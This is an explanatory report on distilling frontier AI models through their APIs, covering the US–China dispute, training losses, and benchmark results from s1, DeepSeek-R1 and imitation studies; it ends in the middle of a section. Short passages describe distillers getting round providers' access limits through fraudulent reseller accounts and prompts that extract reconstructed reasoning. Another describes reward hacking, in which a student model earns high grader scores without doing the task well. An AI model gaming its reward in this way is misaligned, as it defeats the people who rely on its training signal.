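# Training on the outputs of frontier AI models from permissive jurisdictions

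## What distillation is and why borders matter to it

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. AI companies routinely use it to make small, cheap versions of their own large models. A developer can also distill a stronger model from a company in another country if it can put questions to that model, whether or not the company agrees. US companies and the US government accuse Chinese developers of doing this on a large scale. Nearly all the public evidence concerns China, and most of the figures come from the companies alleging the copying rather than from outside measurement.

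### How developers build a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Training has two stages.

In the first stage, pretraining, the developer runs an enormous collection of text, and often images and audio, through the model. A language model reads and writes in tokens, units of roughly a short word or part of one, and its task at this stage is mostly to predict the next token. Whenever it predicts badly, an algorithm adjusts its internal numbers, called weights or parameters. The run takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has absorbed a great deal about language and the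 world but has not yet been trained to follow instructions or work through a long problem.

Post-training is all the training after that. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example responses, such as good answers to medical questions or working solutions to programming tasks. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and the training adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says post-training needs only a moderate amount of computing power but a lot of labour, because people have to write, rank and check the examples.

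Many recent models also learn in post-training to write out intermediate steps before giving a final answer. These steps are called the reasoning trace, or "chain of thought", and providers often hide them from users. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger models and pretraining runs. This matters for distillation because a teacher's answers serve mainly as post-training material.

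### What an API sells, and what a distiller does with it

A developer can publish a model's weights so that anyone can download, run and modify it. This is called an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall it. The developer can instead keep the weights on its own servers and sell access. Business customers usually get access through an application programming interface (API). The customer's software sends a prompt, the model returns a response, and the provider charges by the token. One prompt and its response are called an exchange.

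An API customer therefore buys text but does not get the model itself. Helen Toner, who leads a technology policy centre at Georgetown University and formerly sat on OpenAI's board, estimated in her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that the weights of a leading model fill a file of several terabytes. Anyone who stole that file would have all of the model's abilities at once, without needing a research team or a training run. Toner told the senators that distillation cannot take a whole model in this way. It lets a developer speed up or skip certain phases of building its own.

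The distiller collects prompts on the subjects it cares about, sends them to the teacher, discards the bad responses and fine-tunes its student on the rest. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other records, published by The Straits Times in November 2026 as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, includes a small, well-documented case. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translating them with a cheaper OpenAI model, and assembling 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these to further train Qwen2.5-72B, which belongs to the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen family and was already a large pretrained model. The examples could also be reused, and a former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction is being able to use the result of one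 expensive query repeatedly.

The number of answers a distiller needs depends on its goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a state-of-the-art teacher. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, estimates that serious models are fine-tuned on around a million prompts. He adds that good prompts are now often harder to get than good answers.

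Distillation is much older than the dispute over it. Boix-Adserà (2024), in *Towards a theory of model distillation*, cites 2006 work on approximating a complicated model with a simpler one. The name comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), in which the Google researchers Hinton, Vinyals and Dean credited the earlier "model compression" of Rich Caruana and his collaborators. They wanted models that needed less computation to run. In one of their experiments, a single speech-recognition model classified 58.9% of short slices of sound correctly, ten models with pooled predictions classified 61.1%, and one student model trained on the pooled predictions classified 60.8%. The student had access to the probability that the teachers gave to every possible answer, whereas someone distilling through an API today mostly has only text. By 2023 researchers were using answers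 from large language models to teach smaller ones to follow instructions, and *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) places this work in a direct line from the 2015 paper to the current dispute over APIs. That dispute began on 29 January 2025, when TechCrunch reported, in an article that *RAPID* (2026) cites, that Microsoft was looking into whether the Chinese developer DeepSeek had improperly used OpenAI's API. In February 2026 the US developer Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of large campaigns against its Claude models. The White House followed in April with a memo, which Axios reported in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), and in September the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory.

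### With permission and without it

Most distillation happens inside a single company. Google makes its fast, low-cost Gemini Flash models by distilling its larger Gemini models, as Toner told the Senate. Companies also use distillation for purposes other than making smaller models. According to Interconnects, the makers of MAI-Thinking-1, a 2026 reasoning model, used reinforcement learning to train three specialist versions, in areas such as science, and then fine-tuned one model on the specialists' traces to combine their skills. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) reports that distillation is widespread in the post-training of that year's frontier models. Distillation within a company is uncontroversial because the same company owns the teacher and the student.

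A customer may also distil somebody else's model with permission, or distil an open-weight model whose licence allows it. Academic researchers routinely train on the outputs of commercial models, and Toner says the field largely regards this as legitimate so long as they are not building a commercial competitor. For companies, it has become easier to use open-weight models. The US developer Thinking Machines pretrained its Inkling model itself, then used outputs from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to start supervised fine-tuning. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, an investor's essay, notes that using outputs from GPT or Claude in the same way would not have been allowed. Open-weight models are not necessarily worse teachers. Lambert reports that teams who publish their whole training recipe have struggled to make use of the strongest teachers,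 and that a smaller, less obvious model is often a better teacher.

Distillation is unauthorised when it breaks the provider's terms or its rules on who may have access. OpenAI's terms restrict using its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's forbid training a competing system without its permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method". It also says that a single prompt from an unauthorised distillation campaign may look harmless. The company says it recognises a campaign by volume and repetition, with variations on one prompt arriving tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

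The technique is the same in all of these cases and only the permission differs, so some cases are hard to classify. In April 2025 Alibaba researchers described using OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material for smaller Qwen models. They published it as research, but Qwen competes with OpenAI's products, and it is unclear from the Reuters account whether any exception in OpenAI's terms covered the work. Some foreign developers buy logs of other people's conversations with a model instead of querying it themselves, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). These buyers may never have agreed to the provider's terms.

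Companies and officials usually speak of "adversarial distillation" or "distillation attacks". Interconnects' *The distillation panic* objects that people will come to associate the word "attack" with distillation in general, including the academic and commercial uses that spread AI through the economy. It accepts that some Chinese developers are breaking into or tricking APIs to get more out of them, and that stopping this matters. The objection is partly persuasive, since even the US government's advisory, quoted in Kobie (2026), *What is AI distillation?*, calls distillation "a legitimate and useful technique". Congress has not defined "distillation attacks", but a House bill of October 2026, described in MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*, would have the US standards agency work with industry to define the term.

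### What makes a jurisdiction permissive

A permissive jurisdiction, or haven, is a place whose law or enforcement does not stop local developers from distilling foreign models against the provider's terms. The rest of its AI policy is irrelevant to the definition. A country could license every chatbot, censor their output and punish careless developers, and still be a haven if a local company could train on a foreign rival's outputs without consequences. Even a country with almost no AI law would not be a haven if its courts reliably enforced the provider's contract.

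China is the usual example of a permissive jurisdiction, but its government's policy is milder than the word "haven" may suggest. Reuters found that Chinese government documents encourage distillation but contain no instruction to distil American models. In January 2026 eight government agencies published a policy package on AI in manufacturing that supports model training, fine-tuning and distillation for industrial use. The aim is cheap models that factories can run. In July, US officials raised the collection of outputs from American models with Chinese regulators in Chengdu. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitment, according to an unnamed US official cited by The Straits Times. Chinese developers have since asked their industry regulator where ordinary use of a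 foreign model ends and organised collection begins, which suggests that the boundary was unclear to them too.

Jurisdictions are permissive to different degrees, and the United States is not among the strictest. Tiwari (2026) argues in *Learning or Extraction?*, a post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, that distillation is "not obviously illegal" there. The two distillation bills she discusses cover only foreign actors, so neither would apply to an American company that quietly trained on another company's outputs. A US provider does have a contract claim against a domestic customer who breaks its terms. Those terms may also formally bind a customer abroad, but they are much less useful where the local courts or authorities will not enforce them.

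Borders also determine who may buy access. Anthropic does not sell Claude commercially in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, and it says that Chinese developers get round this through resellers who run large networks of fraudulent accounts. The United States restricts the export of advanced AI chips to China, but a model's answers are text and can still reach developers there. Anthropic, which has consistently supported the chip controls, argues that distillation undermines them by giving Chinese developers another way to close the gap. It also says that distilling at scale requires advanced chips. If so, the controls partly limit distillation too.

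### What a haven might avoid paying for

Free-riding is gaining from an investment without sharing its cost. Much of the dispute stems from the suspicion that a country could free-ride by tolerating unauthorised distillation while companies elsewhere pay for frontier pretraining. This claim is too vague to test without specifying which of the frontier developer's costs a distiller avoids, which it must still pay, and whether the arrangement depends on the teacher model remaining available.

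What distillation saves a developer is easiest to see in training data. Toner divides what goes into a model into algorithms, data and hardware, and places distillation mainly under data, because the teacher's answers replace examples that people would otherwise have to write or the developer's own models would have to find. The effect on pretraining is less clear. A teacher gives good answers partly because of its pretraining, so a student that learns from those answers benefits indirectly from the money spent on it. But the student does not receive the teacher's base model, so its developer must still pretrain one or start from an open-weight model that somebody else pretrained. The developer must also do the rest of post-training. Lambert describes fine-tuning on a teacher's answers as the start of a long process, in which the developer must generate and filter more data and run a great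 deal of reinforcement learning before its model comes near the best Chinese systems.

Distillation depends on a teacher model that already exists, so the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that it cannot directly advance the state of the art. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying on it too heavily could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. But a provider that closes an account cannot take back the answers it has already sold, and nobody can withdraw an open-weight teacher, so losing access would hinder the training of future student models more than it would affect existing ones.

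People close to the matter disagree about how much losing access to frontier models' outputs would hurt Chinese developers. A US official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor among several, including engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have an interest in their answer, and the Reuters article gives no measurements to support either. Toner, who has less at stake, thinks distillation is unlikely to be the primary factor, but adds that public information does not show how large its role is. The essay *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) grants that a frontier model's outputs give a student model an excellent start in reasoning, especially if the developer adds them before pretraining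 ends, but doubts that Chinese laboratories would be badly hampered without them.

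## How a model's outputs are turned into training for another

To distill a model, a developer chooses a base model and prompts, collects the teacher model's responses, trains the student model on them, and tests the result. Only collecting the responses has to involve the teacher. Many distillers also use a strong model to write prompts or check responses, but they train the student on their own machines, where the provider cannot see the training.

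### Choosing a base model and prompts

Fine-tuning is brief compared with pretraining, so distillers look for a base model that is already good at the subject. *O1 Replication Journey* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2024), the Shanghai Jiao Tong paper with the 10,750 bilingual examples, used Qwen2.5-Math-72B for its main experiment because of that model's mathematical ability. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which on mathematical tasks generally matches or beats a version with more than twice as many parameters. "Instruct" means that Alibaba had already trained it to follow instructions, so it was not a base model in the strict sense. Starting from such a model saves the distiller a stage of post-training.

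The prompts determine what the student is trained on, and a poor choice can produce a weak student even when the teacher is good. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments on the stages of a distillation pipeline. To compare sources of questions, they built 31,600 examples from each source and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each set, keeping everything else the same. The student trained on one source of maths questions averaged 58.8 on maths tests, while the student trained on another averaged 38.6. Of the two best maths sources, one was written by a language model and the other by humans. Using only the best one or two sources also worked better than mixing eight or sixteen for variety.

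A distiller who runs short of prompts can have a model write more. *DistilQwen2.5* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Alibaba did this with GPT-4, GPT-4o and its own Qwen-max. Each new prompt was based on an existing one and had to set the same type of task. For example, a request for an overview of Newton's first law could become a request to explain Kepler's third law, but not a request for an introduction to Einstein.

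### Collecting and filtering responses

The distiller pairs each prompt with the teacher's response, and adds the reasoning trace if the API returns it. Some requests fail, and Muennighoff and colleagues lost 4,913 of their 59,029 questions to API errors. The distiller can also send the same prompt repeatedly. Guha and colleagues found that this could enlarge a dataset at least sixteenfold, and that the extra examples improved the student significantly. Their experiments also supported Lambert's remark that a less obvious model is often the better teacher. Alibaba's QwQ-32B taught their student better than DeepSeek-R1 did, although QwQ-32B scored lower on the tests they cared about.

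Filtering is meant to remove responses that are wrong, malformed or useless. Software can compare the final answer to a maths problem with a known solution, or run code against tests. Open-ended text is harder to check, so Alibaba used language models to check facts and select the most informative pairs.

It is unclear how much checking the answers helps. Guha and colleagues tried many ways of checking them, and none significantly improved the student. Muennighoff and colleagues kept wrong answers because they wanted the student to learn the process of reasoning. Both teams gained more from filtering the questions, for instance by keeping the difficult ones. However, they worked on maths, code and science, and wrong answers could do more harm where the student is meant to learn facts from the answers.

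### Training when the teacher's probabilities are visible

Training needs a number, called the loss, that falls as the student comes closer to the teacher. The loss that Hinton and colleagues introduced in 2015 assumes that the developer can see the teacher's probabilities, which researchers call white-box distillation. For each possible output $i$, such as each possible next token, a model computes a raw score. Write $v_i$ for the teacher's score and $z_i$ for the student's. A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities, $p_i$ for the teacher and $q_i$ for the student:

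$$p_i(T)=\frac{e^{v_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{v_j/T}},\qquad q_i(T)=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature, normally 1. Raising it flattens the probabilities, so the small ones count for more. Suppose only three tokens can follow "The vehicle outside is a", and the teacher gives "car" a probability of 0.70, "van" 0.29 and "tram" 0.01. At a temperature of 4, the same scores give probabilities of 0.47, 0.37 and 0.16.

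The loss then has two parts:

$$L=\lambda\,T^2\Big(-\sum_i p_i(T)\log q_i(T)\Big)+(1-\lambda)\big(-\log q_c(1)\big)$$

The left part is a cross-entropy, which is smallest when the student's softened probabilities equal the teacher's. The right part rewards the student for giving a high probability to the correct output $c$ at the normal temperature. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two parts, and Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results when the right part counted for much less than the left. They multiply the left part by $T^2$ because raising the temperature shrinks that part's effect on training by roughly the same factor.

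Most of the extra information is in the probabilities of the wrong answers. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a good classifier shown a picture of a BMW gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but one many times larger than it gives "carrot". These ratios show how the teacher generalises. In one experiment, the researchers trained a student to recognise handwritten digits without showing it a single 3. It still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, once they had corrected its general bias against answering "3". That figure is somewhat inflated because they used the test itself to choose the size of the correction, but the student could only have learned the shape of a 3 from the probabilities the teacher gave to "3" for pictures of other digits.

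### Training when the API returns only text

A language model makes a prediction like this at every position in its response. To use Hinton's loss, the distiller would need the teacher's probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position. An API that returns only text supplies one token per position and no probabilities, so the distiller cannot compute the left part of the loss. *SODA* (2026) describes GPT-5 and Claude as returning only text. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adds that the two models may divide text into different tokens, in which case their probabilities do not correspond.

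Even a short list of probabilities would be valuable to a distiller. Wang and colleagues found that the ten most likely tokens held nearly all the probability in the Qwen teachers whose scores they could read. But Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues (2025) proved in *Sparse Logit Sampling* that keeping only the most likely tokens gives the student a biased estimate of the teacher's probabilities.

The usual way to distil from text comes from machine translation. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, proposed matching the probabilities of whole responses instead of single tokens. For a prompt $x$ and every possible response $y$, the loss is

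$$L_{\text{seq}}=-\sum_{y}p(y\mid x)\,\log q(y\mid x)$$

Nobody can compute this sum, because the number of possible responses grows exponentially with their length. Kim and Rush replaced it with a single response, the most probable one that a search through the teacher's outputs could find. They noted that one could also draw responses at random according to the teacher's probabilities, and this is what an API customer normally gets. With $N$ prompts and one response to each, the loss becomes

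$$L_{\text{text}}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{j}\log q\,(y_{n,j}\mid x_n,\,y_{n,<j})$$

where $y_{n,j}$ is token $j$ of response $n$ and $y_{n,<j}$ is everything before it. This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The student reads the prompt and the response so far, and the training raises the probability of the token that the teacher actually wrote.

The three-token example shows what the distiller loses. Suppose the student gives "car" a probability of 0.50 and the other two tokens 0.25 each. At a temperature of 1, training adjusts the student's score for each token in proportion to the target probability minus the student's probability. If the API returns the word "car", the target is 1 for "car" and 0 for everything else.

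| Next token | Teacher | Student | Push, with full probabilities | Push, with only the text "car" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| car | 0.70 | 0.50 | +0.20 | +0.50 |
| van | 0.29 | 0.25 | +0.04 | −0.25 |
| tram | 0.01 | 0.25 | −0.24 | −0.25 |

When the distiller has only the text, training pushes "van" and "tram" down equally, although the teacher gives "van" 29 times the probability of "tram" and "van" should be pushed up. If the distiller could sample the next word thousands of times, the average push would approach the one from the full probabilities. But rare tokens take many draws to appear, and after 100 draws there is a 37% chance that "tram" has not appeared. In a long response, repeated samples soon diverge, so the distiller gets only one draw at most positions. If the API always returns the most likely token, repeated sampling does not help.

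Training on text alone still works well in practice. Kim and Rush found that, for a German–English system, the single response they trained on held on average only 1.3% of the teacher's total probability, yet their students came close to their teachers. Alibaba first trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on text prepared with proprietary models, which raised its score on an instruction-following test from 31.43 to 34.78. It then trained the model to match the probabilities of a larger Qwen teacher, which raised the score to 34.86. The comparison is imperfect because the teachers differed and the text training came first, but it gives no sign that training on text alone misses most of the benefit.

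Training on text also has weaknesses. Chi and colleagues found that a student trained this way reused more of the teacher's short phrases than a student trained by their method, yet scored lower. The loss also penalises a student for leaving out any response the teacher might give, so a small student may spread its probability over more kinds of response than it can produce well.

### Testing the student

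The distiller then compares the student with its starting model, and preferably also with the teacher. The comparison fails if the test questions are also in the training data, so careful teams search for long runs of shared words and delete the matches. Small tests are also a problem. The 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition used in many of these papers, has 30 problems, so one more correct answer raises a score by 3.3 percentage points. Muennighoff and colleagues found that scores could change significantly between runs even with the same random seeds, because a tiny numerical difference can change one token and then everything after it.

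Another language model often scores open-ended answers. Chi and colleagues used GPT-4o to score models trained on the outputs of GPT-5-Chat, which comes from the same company. Such a judge may give higher scores to answers in the style of its own model family. They also asked human raters, who mostly preferred answers from models trained with the new method to those from models trained with ordinary fine-tuning.

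### Answers, traces, grades and tasks

A teacher model can supply final answers, reasoning traces, grades for the student's work, or tasks for the student to attempt. Anthropic says it has seen foreign developers collect all four from Claude.

Final answers are the simplest outputs to train on. *KDFP* (2026) cites Vicuna and Alpaca, two models from 2023, as successful examples of training on another model's responses. This works well for tone, format and following instructions, but less well for hard problems, because a student model can learn almost nothing about how to solve a competition problem from the final number alone.

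A reasoning trace supplies the working that an answer alone leaves out, and every token of it becomes a training target. Providers often hide these traces, so distillers ask for substitutes. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) identifies the teacher in the Shanghai paper as o1-mini, a smaller relative of o1 that showed only a summary of its reasoning. It says the researchers prompted o1-mini to expand that summary. Anthropic describes distillers prompting Claude to imagine and write out the reasoning behind a finished response. Text produced this way may differ from the reasoning that led to the answer, but the distiller only needs it to demonstrate the working well.

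Grades work differently, because the student writes the response and the teacher only marks it. A common method is a rubric, a list of criteria with weights. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics to train models on medical and scientific questions that have no single checkable answer. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a formula that turns the marks into one reward:

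$$R=\frac{\sum_{w_k>0}w_k\,g_k+\sum_{w_k<0}|w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k|w_k|}$$

Here $g_k$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $k$ and 0 if it does not, and the weight $w_k$ is negative if the criterion describes something undesirable. For example, a rubric might give 5 points for naming the right drug, 3 for warning about an interaction and −2 for inventing a reference. A response that names the drug, omits the warning and invents nothing scores (5 + 0 + 2) / 10, or 0.7. The student makes several attempts at the same prompt and is trained on their rewards by reinforcement learning.

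The teacher can also write the tasks, such as programming problems with tests that a correct program must pass. Running the tests produces the reward, so the distiller doesn't need the teacher to solve the problems or grade the answers. Anthropic says that some developers sought tens of thousands of unique tasks for this purpose. If the tests are wrong or incomplete, the training rewards programs that do not work.

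### Why the student need not stop at the teacher's answers

Huang and colleagues argue that a distilled model can never truly surpass its teacher. For pure imitation this is mostly right, because the loss is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Their own result is consistent with the claim, since their mathematics student solved 13 of the 30 AIME problems, while its teacher, o1-mini, solved 21 and OpenAI's o1-preview solved 12. Filtering can loosen the limit somewhat, because a student trained only on the teacher's correct answers imitates the teacher at its best.

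When the teacher grades the student's attempts, its own ability limits the student even less, because a grader can recognize the better of two attempts without being able to write it. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) reports that grades from a language model improved a student even when the grader was the same size as the student, and even when it was the same model the student had started from. On tasks that can be checked with tests, the reward depends very little on the teacher's ability, since a correct solution passes even if the teacher would have missed it. But the student has to succeed sometimes, because if every attempt fails, there is no better one to reinforce.

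Learning from its own attempts also prepares a student model for its own mistakes. A student trained only on good demonstrations can make one error and end up in a situation it never saw in training, where it is likely to make another. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) cites a 2011 result that the total error under imitation alone can grow with the square of a task's length, but grows only in proportion to the length if the student receives corrections in the situations it reaches itself. On a task ten times as long, the error could then grow a hundredfold under imitation alone, compared with tenfold with corrections. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) uses the term on-policy distillation for teacher guidance on the student's own outputs.

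*A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) notes that the student's fresh attempts require new queries to the teacher. Chi and colleagues avoided this by collecting GPT-5-Chat's responses to 200,000 prompts and training a second model, the discriminator, to score the teacher's responses higher than the student's. The discriminator's loss is $-\log\sigma(D(y)-D(\hat y))$, where $D$ is the score, $y$ the teacher's response, $\hat y$ the student's, and $\sigma$ a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The student's reward is $D(\hat y)$. Once the responses are collected, the method needs no access to the teacher, so closing the distiller's account would not stop it. The teacher's ability still limits the student's, however, because the student earns its reward by resembling the teacher.

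Any imperfect grader can also lead to reward hacking, in which the student earns high scores without doing the task well. When Chi and colleagues froze the discriminator instead of updating it alongside the student, the student was writing responses of up to 1,300 tokens within about 300 training steps, and these no longer resembled the teacher's.

### A worked example from early 2025

The s1 project, by Muennighoff and colleagues, used a teacher and a student that far stronger models have since replaced. It is still useful because the team published the data, the code and the finished model.

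The team gathered 59,029 questions from 16 sources. About half came from one collection of online maths problems, and others came from science olympiads, university entrance tests and Stanford's doctoral examinations in statistics. They sent every question to Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking Experimental, whose API returned a reasoning trace and an answer. They also deleted questions that overlapped with their tests.

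They then cut the set in stages. Removing API errors left 54,116 examples, and removing badly formatted ones left 51,581. Next they gave the questions to two Qwen models, one of which they would later train, and dropped every question that either model could answer. That left 24,496. From these they repeatedly chose a subject at random and then a question within it, favouring questions with long traces on the assumption that harder problems need more reasoning. They combined these with 384 examples picked earlier from sources they trusted, for a total of 1,000 examples in about 50 subjects. A Claude model judged only 53.6% of the answers correct.

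Training took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips. The student model went through the examples five times, with the loss computed only on the traces and answers. A week after the release, the team repeated the work with the same questions but traces from DeepSeek-R1, which allows a direct comparison of the two teachers.

| Test (% correct) | Before training | Gemini traces | DeepSeek-R1 traces |
|---|---|---|---|
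| AIME 2024 | 26.7 | 50.0 | 56.7 |
| MATH500 (competition maths) | 84.0 | 92.6 | 94.4 |
| GPQA Diamond (doctoral-level science) | 49.0 | 56.6 | 60.6 |

Gemini scored 60.0 on AIME 2024. The team raised their first student's score on the same test from 50.0 to 56.7 without further training. Whenever the student was about to stop reasoning, they added the word "Wait" to make it continue.

The choice of examples mattered. With 1,000 questions picked at random, the student scored 36.7 on AIME, and with 1,000 picked only for variety it scored 26.7, no better than before training. Training on all 59,000 examples took 394 chip-hours instead of 7 and gave a score of 53.3, which is not reliably different from 50.0 on a 30-problem test.

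Muennighoff and colleagues hypothesize that 1,000 examples were enough because the trillions of tokens in Qwen's pretraining data already included large amounts of reasoning, and the fine-tuning merely activated an ability the model had gained from them. If they are right, the examples were so effective largely because of pretraining that Alibaba had already paid for.

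## What passes to the student and what does not

If fine-tuning mostly activates abilities that a student gained in pretraining, a teacher's answers should help a student with a weak base model only a little. An influential 2023 experiment found roughly this. By 2025 developers had stronger base models and could train on reasoning traces, and their students gained much more.

### Early imitators copied style more than ability

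In early 2023 many people in the technology industry believed that open models trained on ChatGPT's answers had nearly caught up with it. Vicuna's developers, for instance, claimed that it had 90% of ChatGPT's quality. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested this belief by training a series of imitators on between 300,000 and 150 million tokens. The base models were GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, and two of Meta's LLaMA models, with 7 and 13 billion. The main dataset used conversations with ChatGPT that people had already posted online, so the researchers did not need to query ChatGPT for it. About 50,000 examples came from ShareGPT, a website where people share their ChatGPT conversations, and the rest came from a research corpus and chatbots on Discord servers.

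About 70 crowd workers compared the imitators with ChatGPT on 255 prompts without knowing which was which, and they rated around 70% of the imitators' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But the imitators did no better than their base models on standard tests, which were MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects), Natural Questions (factual questions) and HumanEval (short programming problems). Some scores fell as the team added more data, while using a larger base model raised scores steadily.

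The raters had mostly been judging style. In one example, the team asked ChatGPT and their best imitator how one machine-learning algorithm improves on another. Both gave an overview paragraph and then a list of differences. ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct and the imitator's was completely wrong, but a rater without expertise would have struggled to notice. The team had also left coding prompts out of the human comparison because crowd workers could not check them reliably.

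Narrow imitation worked far better. The researchers gave ChatGPT ten questions and answers from Natural Questions and had it generate 6,000 more like them. A student trained only on these improved greatly on that test and came close to ChatGPT's accuracy. The Straits Times similarly says in its report on Chinese developers that distillation can preserve selected skills in a smaller system but cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities.

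Gudibande and colleagues thought the broad imitators failed because ChatGPT had learned far more from the web than LLaMA had, and a dataset perhaps a thousandth the size of the pretraining data could not make up the difference. They concluded that open developers should work on better base models. They also said imitation could replace human-written fine-tuning data if the base model were strong enough. Their experiment used small base models, final answers without reasoning traces, and whatever prompts ChatGPT's users had happened to post, so it does not show that distillation fails in general.

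### Reasoning traces and stronger base models

DeepSeek reported much larger gains in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper introducing its open-weight reasoning model R1. The company assembled about 800,000 training examples, most of them written by R1. About 600,000 were reasoning problems with full traces, in subjects such as mathematics and programming, and the other 200,000 covered tasks such as writing, factual questions and translation. DeepSeek then fine-tuned six models from the Qwen and Llama families on these examples, with no reinforcement learning afterwards.

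The paper also directly compares distillation with learning without a teacher. DeepSeek trained the same base model it used for its 32-billion-parameter student by reinforcement learning alone, for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, code and science.

| Model (% correct) | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 version | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
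| Student, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Student, 14 billion | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Student, 32 billion | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Same 32-billion base, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

On every test, the 32-billion-parameter student beat the version trained only by reinforcement learning, with a margin of more than 25 points on AIME. It also came within about 10 points of a teacher roughly twenty times its size. The smallest student easily beat GPT-4o at competition mathematics but did far worse than GPT-4o on doctoral-level science and programming. Small models can evidently learn to work through a certain kind of problem without acquiring everything else a larger model knows, which is close to what Gudibande and colleagues had found.

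The s1 project trained its student on only 1,000 of R1's traces. DeepSeek's student, the same size but trained on 800 times as many examples, scored about 16 points higher on AIME but only 1.5 points higher on GPQA Diamond. This suggests that a small dataset can provide much of the benefit on some tests, though the comparison is loose because the two teams started from different versions of Qwen2.5-32B and tested in different ways.

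DeepSeek's comparison tested only one recipe for reinforcement learning, and a better one might have narrowed the difference. But Alibaba got a similar result in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). It first trained an 8-billion-parameter student on text from a larger Qwen model, and the student scored 55.0 on AIME 2024. Starting from that same student, reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6, while on-policy distillation from the larger model raised it to 74.4. A customer who gets only text from an API could not copy on-policy distillation exactly, because it uses the teacher's token probabilities.

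Several things changed between the 2023 and 2025 experiments, and neither experiment separates their effects. The later students had better base models, the training data included worked reasoning, and the tests were mostly ones where reasoning helps. According to *On-Policy Distillation* (Lu, 2025), pretraining gives a model general abilities such as world knowledge, and post-training brings out particular behaviour. On this view, Gudibande and colleagues had hoped post-training would add abilities that only pretraining could supply.

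A small experiment in finance supports the idea that some of the gain does not come from the teacher's superior ability. Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026), in *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, fine-tuned American open-weight models on outputs from the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Flash. The students became better at financial reasoning, but a model trained on its own outputs scored the same as one taught by the more advanced Chinese model. The researchers work for CTGT, which releases finance models of this kind and has a commercial interest in showing that they work well.

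These students are also much smaller than the models that Chinese companies compete with. DeepSeek's largest distilled student had 70 billion parameters. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that using American models' responses at each stage of training gives Chinese developers faster and larger gains. That may be right, but a developer whose model is already near the frontier has less left to learn from the teacher, and the experiments above do not measure how much it gains.

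### A stronger teacher can produce a weaker student

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) found in *Distillation Scaling Laws* that the best available teacher is not always the best choice for a small student. They trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text, and measured each model's cross-entropy loss on text it had not seen. This loss is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the word that actually comes next.

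They then fitted a formula that predicts the student's loss, $L_S$, from the teacher's loss, $L_T$, the number of parameters in the student, $N_S$, and the number of tokens in its distillation data, $D_S$:

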